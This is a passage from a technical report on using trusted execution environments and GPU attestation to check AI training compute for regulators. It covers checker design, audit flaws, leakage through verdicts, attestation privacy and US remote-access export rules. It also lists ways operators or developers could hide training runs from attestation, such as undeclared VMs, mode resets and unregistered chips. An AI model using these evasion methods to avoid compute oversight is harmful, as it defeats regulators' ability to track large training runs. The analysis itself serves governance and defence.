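Here dᵢ is a record, i is its position in the dataset, h turns the pair into a large number, and q is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the TEE can hash each record as it enters protected memory and still get the same value for the dataset. Hashing the position with the record stops the operator from supplying record 7 when the program requests record 5.

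Each record takes about 2.4 milliseconds to hash. If the hospital had 200,000 letters, one pass through them would add eight minutes. How much this matters depends on the amount of other work:

| Task | Share of total time spent on certification |
|---|---|
| Preparing data, read from disk | 38% |
| Training GPT-2, data read from disk | 5.6% |
| Training GPT-2, data held in memory | 0.014% |
| Fine-tuning models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1 to 2.3% |
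| Answering one question | 46 to 66% |
| Answering 50 questions in a session | 3.8 to 11.4% |

A single answer takes a long time because the TEE has to hash the entire model first. For the 8-billion-parameter model, hashing took about 27 seconds, whether the user asked one question or fifty. A service that kept the same model loaded could presumably hash it once and reuse the result.

A certificate shows where a model came from, but not whether the data was lawful or the model is safe. The regulator also needs someone to supply the hashes of known models, because it can't identify a model from a hash alone. Gloria Z warns that two quite different models could share a hash if the program does not fix exactly how it lays out the weights before hashing them. Plain hashes are also easy to recognise, so if the hospital used the same letters for two models, both certificates would show the same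 data hash. The TEE could prevent this by mixing a fresh secret number into each hash, but outsiders could then no longer follow the chain themselves, and a checker inside the TEE would have to do it for them.

All these systems are also small compared with what the regulator cares about most. Chantasantitam and colleagues used one GPU and leave training across many machines for later work, including what happens if one machine reports false information. A harder problem, which Baker and colleagues list as open, is working out what code is running, and where the model and data are, when the developer may be trying to hide them. A developer could mislead a checker by disguising a training program as something else, just as a disguised power signal misleads a classifier.

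### The price of doing without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the TEE's signature. The hospital would express its whole computation as a very large set of equations and prove that its secret data and model satisfy them. The regulator would not have to trust Nvidia, Intel or any chip, because it could check the proof mathematically.

This is too slow for training. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG11, an image-recognition model that is tiny by today's standards. If the hospital's three-day fine-tuning job had 10,000 steps, the proof would take 104 days even if each step took only 15 minutes. At the table's highest rate for fine-tuning, certificates from a TEE would add about an hour and a half. Gloria Z reports that proofs also slow ordinary inference by several orders of magnitude.

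The difference arises because a zero-knowledge proof adds more overhead as the computation it covers gets more complex. A TEE runs the same software almost unchanged, so its overhead stays a roughly constant fraction of the computation. Imamura also notes that some of the most efficient proof systems need several parties to generate shared parameters beforehand, and users must trust that they did so honestly.

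Zero-knowledge proofs look more useful for small statements at the end of the process. A TEE could sign the hidden total of operations, and a short proof could then show that the total was below 10^25. The regulator would still rely on the chip for an accurate total.

### The hospital's job with a checker

Suppose the regulator wants to know whether the hospital's job stayed below 10^25 operations and whether it started from a base model on a public list of permitted models. The regulator can answer the first question from the hospital's bill, but answering the second requires examining the job itself.

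The regulator publishes the source code of a checker. The hospital, or a privacy group that it trusts, reads the code and compiles it to confirm the expected measurement. The operator reads it too, since it will run in its building. All three have to approve it, and the job then goes as follows:

1. The operator starts a CVM whose software image contains the checker. The hospital and the regulator each send a nonce, and the CPU and the eight GPUs sign their reports.
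2. The hospital's key server compares the measurements with the approved ones. If they match, it releases the keys for the patient notes, the training program and the base model. The regulator never holds these keys.
3. The checker hashes the base model and looks it up on the list. It then starts the training program in a sandbox with no network connection, and supplies the data itself so that it can count the tokens.
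4. When training ends, the checker estimates the number of operations. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on a billion tokens needs about 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10^20.
5. The checker encrypts the finished model for the hospital and writes a statement for the regulator: "below 10^25: yes; base model on list: yes".
6. The CVM puts a hash of the statement and the regulator's nonce into a free field in a new CPU report, and the CPU signs it.

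The signature on the final statement therefore comes from Intel's or AMD's key. The GPU's report has no field for such a statement, so sharing an attestation root for claims about the workload means sharing at least two roots, from different companies.

| Party | During the job | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Controls the keys and the training program | Has the finished model and a copy of the statement |
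| Operator | Can see encrypted traffic, its timing and its volume | Knows which checker ran and how many chip-hours to bill |
| Regulator | Receives the first reports, with the checker's hash | Has two answers and a fresh signature |
| Intel or AMD, and Nvidia | May receive requests to verify the reports | May know which chips someone checked, and when |

The regulator doesn't learn which permitted model the hospital used, how many tokens it trained on, or anything about the notes. For narrow questions like these, the first premise can hold even for the workload itself. A checker for a question such as "is this model safe?" is much harder to write, because the two sides would have to agree on what "safe" means before they could agree on the code.

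The arrangement still runs a program chosen partly by the regulator on the same machine as the patient notes. This checker can read everything, so the hospital's protection depends on limiting what it can send out. Public code and a sealed network connection help a great deal, but a hospital is not well placed to find a subtle flaw in someone else's program. An independent reviewer would have to examine the code on the hospital's behalf, and again after every update.

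### What launch measurements leave out

The hospital's check in step 2 covers the software the CVM started with. Anything the measurement misses can change without changing the hash. For example, if the checker read its threshold from an unmeasured settings file, the operator could replace 10^25 with 10^27, and every signature would still be valid.

Companies that sell private AI services already face this problem. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing handle AI requests on company servers designed so that the company can't look inside. Gloria Z describes the pattern behind such services, in which the user's app checks an attestation before it opens an encrypted channel, and the company publishes enough for outsiders to inspect the software on the server. Schnabl and colleagues cite Apple's system as an example of this openness. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation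 Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft's confidential inference service on Azure publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

WhatsApp's service uses AMD CVMs and Nvidia GPUs to summarise messages, so it closely resembles the hospital's setup. A security firm audited it before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four in detail:

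| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The system loaded environment variables (settings for programs) after taking the measurement | Make the CVM load malicious code at startup while the attestation stayed valid | Allow only safe characters and block dangerous variables |
| The measurement left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware | Invent a fake device with access to the CVM's private memory | A custom bootloader that checks the tables |
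| The app believed the firmware's own statement of its security version | Run old, breakable firmware and claim that it was up to date | Check the version against AMD's signed certificate |
| Reports contained no fresh random number | Steal one report and its keys, then impersonate the service indefinitely | Tie each report to one connection |

None of these attacks breaks a hash or forges a signature. Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly before launch, and explained why it left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws lay in how Meta had built and deployed the system, not in the idea of a TEE, but expects other companies to repeat them. It also found that outsiders still couldn't fully reproduce the software images. Even Meta, with a large engineering team and an outside auditor, had these gaps, and a checker that a regulator wrote on a modest budget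 would probably have similar ones.

Even a complete measurement covers only the system's state at startup. An attacker who later breaks into the operating system can replace programs or switch off the checker without changing the original report. Gloria Z points out that including a program in the image doesn't guarantee that anyone runs it. One remedy is to use an image with no remote login, no package manager and as little else to attack as possible. Tinfoil, which sells private inference, starts with a small program that enforces a measured settings file and collects the GPU's attestation before anything else happens.

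Linux can also record a hash of each file that the CVM opens, and extend the record into a register that the operating system can't rewrite. This shows much more of what ran over the whole three days, but the record would list the hospital's own files by name and hash, so a regulator who received it would learn far more than the two answers. To protect privacy, the checker could read the record inside the CVM and report only whether it contained anything unexpected. The record still wouldn't reveal an attack entirely in memory.

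### How much a verdict can carry

A dishonest checker can leak data without a network connection by hiding it in its verdict. A free-text comment of a few hundred characters could contain most of a discharge letter. A score between 0 and 10,000 can carry up to 13 bits. If the checker can also choose which second of an hour to release the score, the timing can carry almost 12 more bits.

A yes-or-no answer given at a fixed time carries only one bit, but a checker that ran every night could leak a secret one bit at a time. A ten-digit patient number would take 34 answers. The checker would have to give some false answers, and someone might notice, though perhaps not if nobody could see the correct ones.

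As with operation counts, the best defence is for the measured code to fix the format, timing and number of answers. Schnabl and colleagues release one overall result per test for a related reason. In AVERI's test, the auditor's staff decrypted the model's full answers and graded them by hand. Human grading makes sense for judging whether an answer about chemical weapons is dangerous, but it releases far more information from the TEE than a score would. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that someone who asks a model enough questions may be able to reconstruct parts of it from the answers, however well the TEE protects the weights.

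A regulator that publishes its test code would risk a reviewer finding any deliberate leak. But a regulator might keep the code secret so that developers don't know exactly which tests it runs. The approved list of functions in Trask and colleagues' proposal would stop hidden code from opening a connection, but not from choosing a score that encodes confidential information. If the regulator hides its test code, the tenant should insist on a coarser verdict, which could encode less.

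### From approval to compulsory scanning

Once every job needs an approved checker, whoever approves checkers can decide what people may run. The same mechanism can equally well check for other things. Gloria Z suggests that a TEE could pass all prompts through safety classifiers and send flagged ones to a second private system, which would decide what to do about them. A classifier that flags requests for help with bioweapons and one that flags criticism of the government would both have valid hashes and signatures, so only the list of approved software would distinguish them. Gloria Z supports TEE-based oversight, but counts the erosion of privacy in the name of AI governance among the worst ways it could fail.

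The hospital has some protection that users of an ordinary cloud lack. Any change to the checker changes its measurement, so the hospital would notice a new version and could refuse to release its keys. Outsiders can use the same method to verify that a government's AI system isn't spying on people. But refusing to release the keys would do the hospital little good if the law required the new version, since it would then get no GPUs. The chip can't limit what the checker may test for, so someone would have to set those limits.

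Baker and colleagues suggest verifying only uses of computing that involve thousands of chips for several months, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The size limit seems more useful for protecting ordinary tenants. A law could require checkers only for customers above, say, a tenth of the EU's threshold and rely on chip-hour bills for everyone else, which would keep the regulator's software out of the hospital's CVM.

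## Who can link the reports and who sees them

Even when a checker reduces its verdict to one bit, the verdict comes in a report signed by a particular chip and requested at a particular time. The second premise of the case for sharing is that such reports don't expose tenants when somebody links or observes them. Reports are linkable if somebody can tell that they come from the same chip or tenant. Linkability is high with today's Nvidia GPUs because each GPU's result includes a unique identifier, a 48-digit number in Intel's sample, that is the same whoever asks.

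### What a month of reports gives away

Suppose the hospital retrains its model every week, and an insurer rents the same server as soon as the hospital has finished. Each tenant checks the GPUs once, before uploading any data. Anyone who collected the checks would have a list like this:

| Time of the check | GPUs | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March, 20:04 | 1 to 8 | Hospital |
| Thursday 5 March, 20:31 | 1 to 8 | Insurer |
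| Monday 9 March, 20:03 | 1 to 8 | Hospital |
| Thursday 12 March, 20:15 | 1 to 8 | Insurer |

The checks happen only at startup, but the list also shows roughly when each job ended. The insurer couldn't use the GPUs until the hospital had finished, so the hospital's first job lasted at most 72 hours and 27 minutes. That is about 580 GPU-hours, or $1,740 at $3 per GPU-hour. After a month, the collector knows the hospital's schedule and most of its computing budget.

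Deleting the account names does not reliably hide who ran the jobs. If a hospital engineer mentions at a conference that the first job began on the evening of 2 March, a listener can fill in the name in the first row and guess the name in the third from the weekly pattern.

An AI developer has more to lose. A list showing that 8,192 different GPUs started within an hour would reveal a large training run months before the developer announced a model, and competitors and investors would pay for that information.

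The operator already knows all this because it takes the bookings and sends the bills. The danger of linkable reports is that they give similar knowledge to parties without booking records, mainly Nvidia and the regulator.

### What Nvidia's services receive

Checking a GPU can involve three Nvidia services: the Remote Attestation Service, a service for reference values, and an Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service for revoked certificates.

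| Observer | Which GPUs | Who is checking them |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Its own eight | Itself |
| Operator | All of them | Known from its bookings |
| Remote Attestation Service | Those in the report | IP address, and usually an account |
| Revocation service | Those whose certificates it looks up | The same |
| Reference-value service | The request names only a firmware version | The same |

In its *Product-Specific Terms for NVIDIA Confidential Computing* (2026), Nvidia says its attestation services collect device attestation data, service metadata and telemetry from its attestation software, and may also collect IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify a GPU. Nvidia says it will delete the data when it no longer needs it for providing the service, security, debugging or troubleshooting, but it sets no time limit. The list of data also includes the GPU's "device unique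 identity key pair". Nvidia presumably means only the public half of the pair, because only the SEC2 processor can read the fused secret key.

Companies that build commercial products on the technology must keep their own usage records for at least three years after their subscription ends, and Nvidia may audit them. The terms don't specify whether these records must list individual chips.

Nvidia runs the Remote Attestation Service in an attested enclave, which protects the checks from tampering. Nvidia can still learn who requested a check, since it collects IP addresses and device identities, according to the service's privacy notice.

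Requests have also become easier to trace to a customer. Nvidia announced that from 15 August 2025 users would need an API key, a code sent with each request, and that it would slow down requests without one. Getting a key requires an Nvidia account. If the hospital uses Intel's service, Nvidia presumably sees Intel's IP address rather than the hospital's. But Intel recommends that customers supply an Nvidia key for production use, and it forwards that key to Nvidia with the GPU evidence.

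So the second premise fails under the usual arrangement when Nvidia is the observer. Nothing in these documents suggests that Nvidia uses the data to track tenants, but it could, and a court order or a break-in could give the same data to someone else.

### What local verification avoids

If the hospital checks the report inside its own CVM, Nvidia doesn't receive the report, but the check still involves the other two services, as Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows. The request for reference values is fairly harmless. An example in the IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* specifies a firmware version, which thousands of devices may share.

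The revocation request reveals more because it includes the certificate's serial number, as Nvidia's *API Documentation* shows. Gu and colleagues found that the verifier sends a request for each certificate in the chain, and the device identity certificate belongs to a single GPU. Even if the hospital showed its report to no one, Nvidia would learn that someone at the hospital's address had checked those eight GPUs at 20:04 on Monday.

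Caching the answers reduces the number of requests. Nvidia's *OCSP Client* includes a function for this, and in Nvidia's sample an answer is valid for one day. Nvidia also offers Trust Outpost, which keeps revocation data and reference values on the customer's premises. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for sites with no internet connection or strict rules about where data may go, but customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it.

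A single cache for a whole building would hide from Nvidia which tenant was checking a chip. It would have to refresh the revocation status of all 10,000 GPUs every day, because a cache that fetched it only on demand would still show Nvidia the first check of each chip. With daily refreshes, a chip that Nvidia revoked in the morning might still pass until the next one.

A simpler remedy would be for Nvidia to publish a complete list of revoked certificates, as Intel does for its CPUs. Anyone can download the list without revealing which certificate they are checking. At 16 bytes per serial number, a list of 10,000 revoked GPUs would take up only 160 kilobytes. Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of website certificates, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025, largely for privacy reasons, and now relies on such lists.

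### Two routes to the regulator

Nvidia is only one observer, and how much the regulator sees depends partly on how the verifier's result reaches it. In RFC 9334's passport model, the hospital carries the result to the regulator. Birkholz and colleagues note that the hospital can also keep the result and show it to others. The verifier doesn't have to learn who those others are.

In the background-check model, the regulator forwards the hospital's evidence to the verifier and can copy the chip identifiers in it. The verifier learns which chips the regulator is interested in and when, so if Nvidia is the verifier, it would find out that a regulator was looking into its customers.

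| Route | Who sees the chip identifiers | Does the verifier learn of the regulator's interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Passport, full result | Verifier and regulator | No |
| Passport, short result | Verifier only | No |
| Background check, readable evidence | Verifier and regulator | Yes |
| Background check, encrypted evidence and short result | Verifier only | Yes |

Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann (2026) propose the encrypted version in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, an early draft on what they call coercive uses of attestation. RFC 9334 mostly assumes that the attesting party wants to prove its device trustworthy, and they argue that it says too little about verifiers or relying parties that use the exchange to extract information. In their design, the hospital encrypts its evidence so that only an approved verifier can read it, and the regulator only passes it along.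 The regulator would still see the identifiers if the verifier's answer repeated them, so they also want verifiers to return as little as the regulator's decision requires.

Nvidia's result format comes close to allowing a short passport. According to Nvidia's reference list, the overall result contains a pass or fail, a nonce and hashes of the detailed claims, and the claims themselves are in a separate part. The hospital could show the regulator the overall result and withhold the details. But most of the detailed claims are just "true", so a regulator with a list of chip identifiers might work out the rest by testing guesses against the hashes, unless each set of claims included a secret random number.

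A nonce can also identify a report. If the regulator gives the hospital a nonce that nobody else has, the regulator can recognise any later copy of the report. Birkholz and colleagues describe an alternative called an epoch ID, a number that a distributor sends to everyone at regular intervals. If all tenants used Monday's number on Monday, their reports would be provably recent and the number would not distinguish one tenant from another. But an attacker who delays the numbers can pass off old evidence as new.

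### Why a regulator has to tell chips apart

A regulator needs some identifiers. Suppose an operator registers 10,000 GPUs and then secretly ships 2,000 of them to Shenzhen. If reports were completely unlinkable, 2,000 of the remaining GPUs could each report twice, and the regulator would receive 10,000 valid reports. With identifiers, it would find only 8,000 different chips. Location checks without identifiers have the same weakness, because a single GPU in Kuala Lumpur could respond in place of every GPU supposed to be there.

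The hospital, by contrast, needs to know that its eight GPUs are genuine and distinct, but it gains little from recognising them again next month. It doesn't want the regulator to match reports it receives with those sent to the insurer. The hospital and the regulator can both have what they need if the regulator can recognise a chip only in reports addressed to the regulator.

### A different name for each audience

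The cryptography for this is more than twenty years old. Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004), in *Direct anonymous attestation*, devised a scheme for the Trusted Platform Module, a computer's separate security chip. It lets a chip prove that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is. Applied to a GPU, it would work like this:

1. The GPU picks a secret number, x. Nvidia confirms that the GPU is genuine and signs a credential for x without seeing x.
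2. When someone requests a report, the GPU proves in zero knowledge that it has a valid credential. The proof shows neither x nor the credential.
3. The GPU adds a pseudonym and proves that it used the same x to compute it, so it can't invent a new identity for every report.

The pseudonym has the form

pseudonym = H(scope)^x

where the scope is a text naming the audience, such as "EU regulator 2026", and H turns that text into a number. The GPU calculates the power in a mathematical group in which finding x from the result is impractical. Bringer, Chabanne and colleagues, in *Efficient and Strongly Secure Dynamic Domain-Specific Pseudonymous Signatures for ID Documents*, state the resulting rule: two signatures can be linked if, and only if, they use the same scope.

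An example with small numbers shows how this works for a regulator and two tenants, a hospital and an insurer. The arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. H gives 2 for the regulator, 3 for the hospital and 6 for the insurer. GPU A has the secret 7, and a second GPU has the secret 4. For GPU A and the regulator, 2^7 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 13.

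| | Regulator sees 2^x | Hospital sees 3^x | Insurer sees 6^x |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU A (x = 7) | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| GPU B (x = 4) | 16 | 12 | 8 |

GPU A always appears to the regulator as 13 and GPU B as 16, so the regulator can count two chips and notice if one reports twice. If the regulator, the hospital and the insurer compare their lists, nothing in them shows that 13, 2 and 3 belong to the same GPU. With numbers this small, they could find the match by trying every possible secret, but a real secret would have around 2^256 possible values, too many to try. Nvidia couldn't match the pseudonyms either, because it never saw x.

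The regulator can still keep a registry. Each GPU could report its regulator pseudonym when Nvidia sells it, and the registry would list that pseudonym with the buyer and serial number. If the scope included the date, as in "EU regulator, March 2026", the regulator could count chips within a month but couldn't track a chip from March to April. That would work better for an annual census than for finding smuggled chips. A tenant that doesn't need to recognise a GPU later can use a new random scope each time to get a new pseudonym.

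The GPU's firmware or the tenant's CVM would need to reject requests to sign with another party's scope. Otherwise, the regulator could get a GPU to sign with the hospital's scope, obtain the hospital's pseudonym for that GPU, and link the two sets of reports.

A dishonest issuer is another threat. Nvidia could give one GPU a credential from a group with no other members, so proving that a report came from a genuine chip in that group would identify the GPU. A public record showing one issuing key for each GPU model would make this easy to detect. Smyth, Ryan and Chen, in *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, found a vulnerability in the original scheme that a passive eavesdropper could exploit, and they published a corrected version.

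Standards work has been slow. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2026) maps the scheme to the roles in RFC 9334. The draft reached its working group's last call for comments but expired in September 2026 without becoming a standard.

### Revocation, and why Intel gave up EPID

Anonymity makes it harder to withdraw trust from a broken chip. If a thief extracts x and publishes it, every verifier can compute the pseudonym H(scope)^x for its own scope and reject it. If the thief keeps x private, verifiers can't compute which pseudonyms to block.

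Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a later scheme of the same kind, handles this second case. A verifier that distrusts a signature puts it on a shared list, and every chip must then prove that it produced none of the signatures on the list. With 1,000 signatures on the list, each new report needs 1,000 extra proofs.

A regulator with a fixed scope has an easier job because it can block the suspicious pseudonym. It can also detect copying. If a smuggler loaded one stolen secret into 500 cheap computers, all 500 would have the same regulator pseudonym and count as one GPU. But the regulator couldn't tell the hospital which pseudonym to reject, because it can't translate its own pseudonyms into the hospital's.

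Intel used EPID for SGX, its older technology for protecting single programs, and verifiers had to send the reports to an online Intel service. Some data-centre customers couldn't reach the internet while their software ran, or didn't want to leave decisions about trust to Intel. EPID's anonymity also had little value to a company checking its own servers. In 2018 Intel introduced an alternative based on ordinary certificates, which an operator can download in advance and keep on site. Intel's newer CVM technology uses these certificates, and the company closed the EPID service in April 2025.

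Privacy considerations change when a regulator reads reports from many tenants. Nvidia's default arrangement combines the less private part of each Intel system. Its certificates identify the chip, and its online requests show who is checking it.

### Separate keys under one root

Giving each audience its own attestation key would need much simpler cryptography. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, derives keys in layers. Each layer mixes the secret it receives with a hash of the next piece of firmware and passes on the result. One more step could separate the audiences:

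layer secret = KDF(fused secret, hash of firmware)
tenant key = KDF(layer secret, "tenant")
regulator key = KDF(layer secret, "regulator")

KDF is a key derivation function, a one-way calculation that produces a new key. The first line resembles Gu and colleagues' description of how the H100 derives its attestation key. Because the two extra keys would serve separate purposes, someone who stole the tenant key couldn't sign reports for the regulator, and neither the tenant nor the regulator could mistake the other's reports for its own.

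Using a different attestation key for each report doesn't by itself make the reports unlinkable. Each key needs a certificate, and if the GPU's device identity key signs both certificates, the hospital and the regulator receive certificate chains that contain the same device identity certificate. They can link the reports by comparing that certificate.

Two other technologies have the same limitation. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which Nvidia's driver uses to talk to the GPU securely, lets a device hold up to eight certificate chains in numbered slots. A regulator's chain could go in one slot and the tenant's in another, but SPDM added explicit support for different keys in different slots only in version 1.3. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, its network chips and newest NVLink switch use version 1.1.

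Caliptra is an open-source security block that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia designed to be built into larger chips. It gives each client, such as a firmware component, a separate context for deriving keys, and one client can't use another's. Governance firmware and confidential computing could therefore have separate contexts, but their certificates would normally lead back to the same device identity.

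Breaking the link requires a certificate authority that signs each audience's key directly and leaves the device identity out of the certificate. The designers of the Trusted Platform Module tried this before they adopted anonymous attestation. The authority must see the device identity to confirm that the chip is genuine, so it can keep a list of which keys belong together. If it colludes with a verifier, or someone obtains its records, the anonymity is lost.

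| Method | Can the hospital and regulator match reports by key or certificate? | Can Nvidia, as issuer, match them? | Status on Nvidia GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attestation key for everyone | Yes | Yes | In use |
| A key per audience, certified by the device | Yes | Yes | No documented option |
| A key per audience, certified directly by Nvidia | No | Yes | No documented option |
| Anonymous attestation with a scope per audience | No | No | No documented option |

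Gu and colleagues describe one attestation key and one certificate chain on the H100. In Intel's examples for Hopper and Blackwell, the client software sends the GPU a nonce and gets back a report and that chain, but it can't specify who the report is for. Separate keys for different audiences could be built on the layered derivation and the SPDM protocol that current GPUs already have, but tenants apparently can't request them. New firmware might be enough to add these keys, since the derivation is a short calculation.

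For domestic rules, keys that Nvidia certifies directly look good enough, because Nvidia already knows which chips it made and the main aim is to keep the regulator from reconstructing tenants' histories. Under a treaty, one side may suspect that the chip maker's government can read the company's records, which seems to justify the extra work of anonymous attestation.

### What can still identify a tenant

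Changing the GPU's keys would do little to prevent linking if the CPU's report still identified the server. Intel's certificates for CVMs identify a particular machine. AMD offers cloud companies a signing key that belongs to the provider rather than the individual processor, and Amazon uses it. Large clouds can therefore run without a different certificate for each chip, though a regulator couldn't use such a key to count servers.

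The remaining claims can also identify a server when combined. Ounsworth and colleagues call such a combination a fingerprint. A building with 10,000 GPUs has 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each. If 4% of the servers run an older driver, a report that names this driver narrows the search to 50. If the report also gives a start time of 20:04, and only one of those 50 started then, it identifies the server. The optional claim about connections to NVLink switches is worse, since Nvidia describes the connections as unique. A verifier should therefore give the regulator "approved firmware: yes" instead of the firmware version and leave out the connections.

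If GPUs report to the regulator whenever a tenant starts a job, the timing of the reports shows how busy the building is, even if the reports are perfectly anonymous. Having every GPU report at noon each day, rented or not, would hide the start times. But requests to a GPU in CC mode go through the tenant's CVM, so a missing report could mean that the chip was stolen or broken, or that the tenant declined to answer.

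## Computation that no attestation mentions

The third premise of the case for sharing is that the reports cover all the computation that matters. Coverage, the share of a facility's computation that its attestations account for, can be low even if nobody forges anything, because each attestation describes one machine at one moment. Undeclared work is harder to find when every expected report arrives with a valid signature, because the regulator has no missing report to trace to a particular chip.

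### How honest reports leave work out

Take a data centre with 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers. The operator, or an AI developer that owns the building, could hide a training run in at least four ways:

- **Start a second virtual machine.** The operator assigns four of a server's GPUs to a declared CVM and the other four to an undeclared one. Gloria Z points out that two CVMs on one machine can't see each other, so the first one's report is correct but incomplete.
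- **Restart in another mode.** The hospital's job ends on Thursday evening. The operator resets the eight GPUs with CC mode off, trains a model over the weekend, and resets them for the next tenant. The GPUs' next report has no field for what happened in between.
- **Use chips that never report.** The operator buys GPUs through a reseller and doesn't register them, or registers them and lists them as broken.
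- **Exaggerate declared work.** A developer declares that an approved job took 1,000 GPUs for a month when it needed only 900. The declarations add up to the building's full capacity, and 100 GPUs are free for something else.

### How much a small gap allows

Gloria Z's rough figure of 100 days for a 1% gap comes from a short calculation. One per cent of 10,000 GPUs is 100, or about 13 servers. At 10^15 operations a second each, they perform 10^17 a second together:

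10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

The calculation assumes that the GPUs run at full speed, and at a more realistic 40% utilisation the run would take 289 days.

| Share left out | GPUs | Days to 10^24 at full speed | Days to 10^24 at 40% | Days to 10^25 at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,157 | 2,894 | 28,935 |
| 1% | 100 | 116 | 289 | 2,894 |
| 5% | 500 | 23 | 58 | 579 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 12 | 29 | 289 |

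By the same arithmetic, the whole building could perform about 3.2 × 10^26 operations in a year. To be sure that fewer than 10^24 went unreported, a regulator would need reports covering 99.7% of that capacity, so at most 32 GPUs could go unexplained. The building could plausibly have more spare and broken GPUs than that. For the EU's threshold of 10^25, 96.8% coverage would be enough. A building with 100,000 GPUs would need 99.97% coverage for the 10^24 threshold and 99.7% for the EU's. A developer could also spread a hidden run over several buildings.

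### What a cloud provider can still notice

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks must identify their customers and act against money laundering. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, cut them off. They already hold most of the information they would need to estimate a job's type, such as large-scale training, and how much computation it used.

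Confidential computing seems to undermine this plan. CC mode hides the GPU's performance counters and most of its utilisation readings, so a provider that could once have recognised a training run on 2,000 GPUs may now see only 2,000 rented GPUs drawing power. It does keep several kinds of record:

| Record | What it still shows in CC mode | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Who signed the contract and, if the checks are thorough, who owns the company | Well-disguised front companies |
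| Billing and chip-hours | How many GPUs a customer had, and for how long | What the customer did with them; the provider's own unbilled work |
| Network data | Which servers exchange traffic, and how much | The contents; work that stays inside one server |
| Power data | Roughly how busy the building or a rack is | Small jobs among large ones |

Whether these records are enough depends on who is hiding the work. If the provider is honest and a customer rents all its computing from it, the records are mostly enough, because the customer's chip-hours limit how much it can compute with or without CC mode. CC mode does make it somewhat harder for the provider to tell a big customer's training from inference, though classifiers that use measurements of the building's power supply could restore part of that ability.

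A customer that splits a run between providers is harder to catch, because each provider sees only its own share. Ansari describes identity checks that would cover a customer's beneficial owners, key personnel and stated purpose. A single provider can easily carry out these checks, but somebody has to combine the results across providers, whether or not CC mode is on.

The records are least useful when the provider is the one hiding the work. Some leading developers run their own data centres, and others have close partnerships with the companies that do. *Governing Through the Cloud* would apply its rules to a company's internal use too, but the records would then come from the party under investigation. CC mode hardly matters in this case, because a provider can leave a workload out of its reports even if it can see everything the workload does.

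Confidential computing reduces what an honest provider can notice, but it causes only a small part of the coverage problem. It might even help providers check details, such as the type of training data, that *Governing Through the Cloud* says they can't currently verify without direct access to a customer's code and data.

### The US remote access rules

The United States began using data centres as intermediaries for export control in November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted GPUs could rent them in a third country. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing cloud computing capacity, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

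BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It covers data centres in any country that provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A Commerce rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) had already made some licences for chip exports to China conditional on the recipient screening its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

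The November rule has four main duties:

1. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into such a data centre.
2. An operator that takes on such customers later, after the chips are installed, needs a licence too.
3. A data centre that already served them above the threshold has 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027, or face "future export restrictions".
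4. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from the countries concerned.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

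Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12,000,000. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A GPU that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. At full speed, they would take 154 days to perform 10^25 operations. Data centres that share work as a unified whole count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's GPUs between two linked sites.

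None of this requires the operator to see workloads. The operator needs to know who owns its customer and how many GPUs the customer can use, and both are in the contract. The threshold is based on capacity, so it doesn't matter whether the customer trains a model or runs a finished one. The customer can therefore keep CC mode on.

One exemption does depend on the workload, because the licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. If a Chinese retailer rented 2,000 GPUs in CC mode for its recommendations, the operator could not see whether the retailer was training a language model on them instead. The operator could rely on the contract or ask the retailer to run an agreed checker inside the CVM. Choosing not to ask would be risky, because US export rules generally treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

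Nvidia says it is implementing the rules worldwide, and it supports legislation to give them a statutory basis. In its statement on cloud access, Nvidia does not mention any technical check of what customers run. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important issues.

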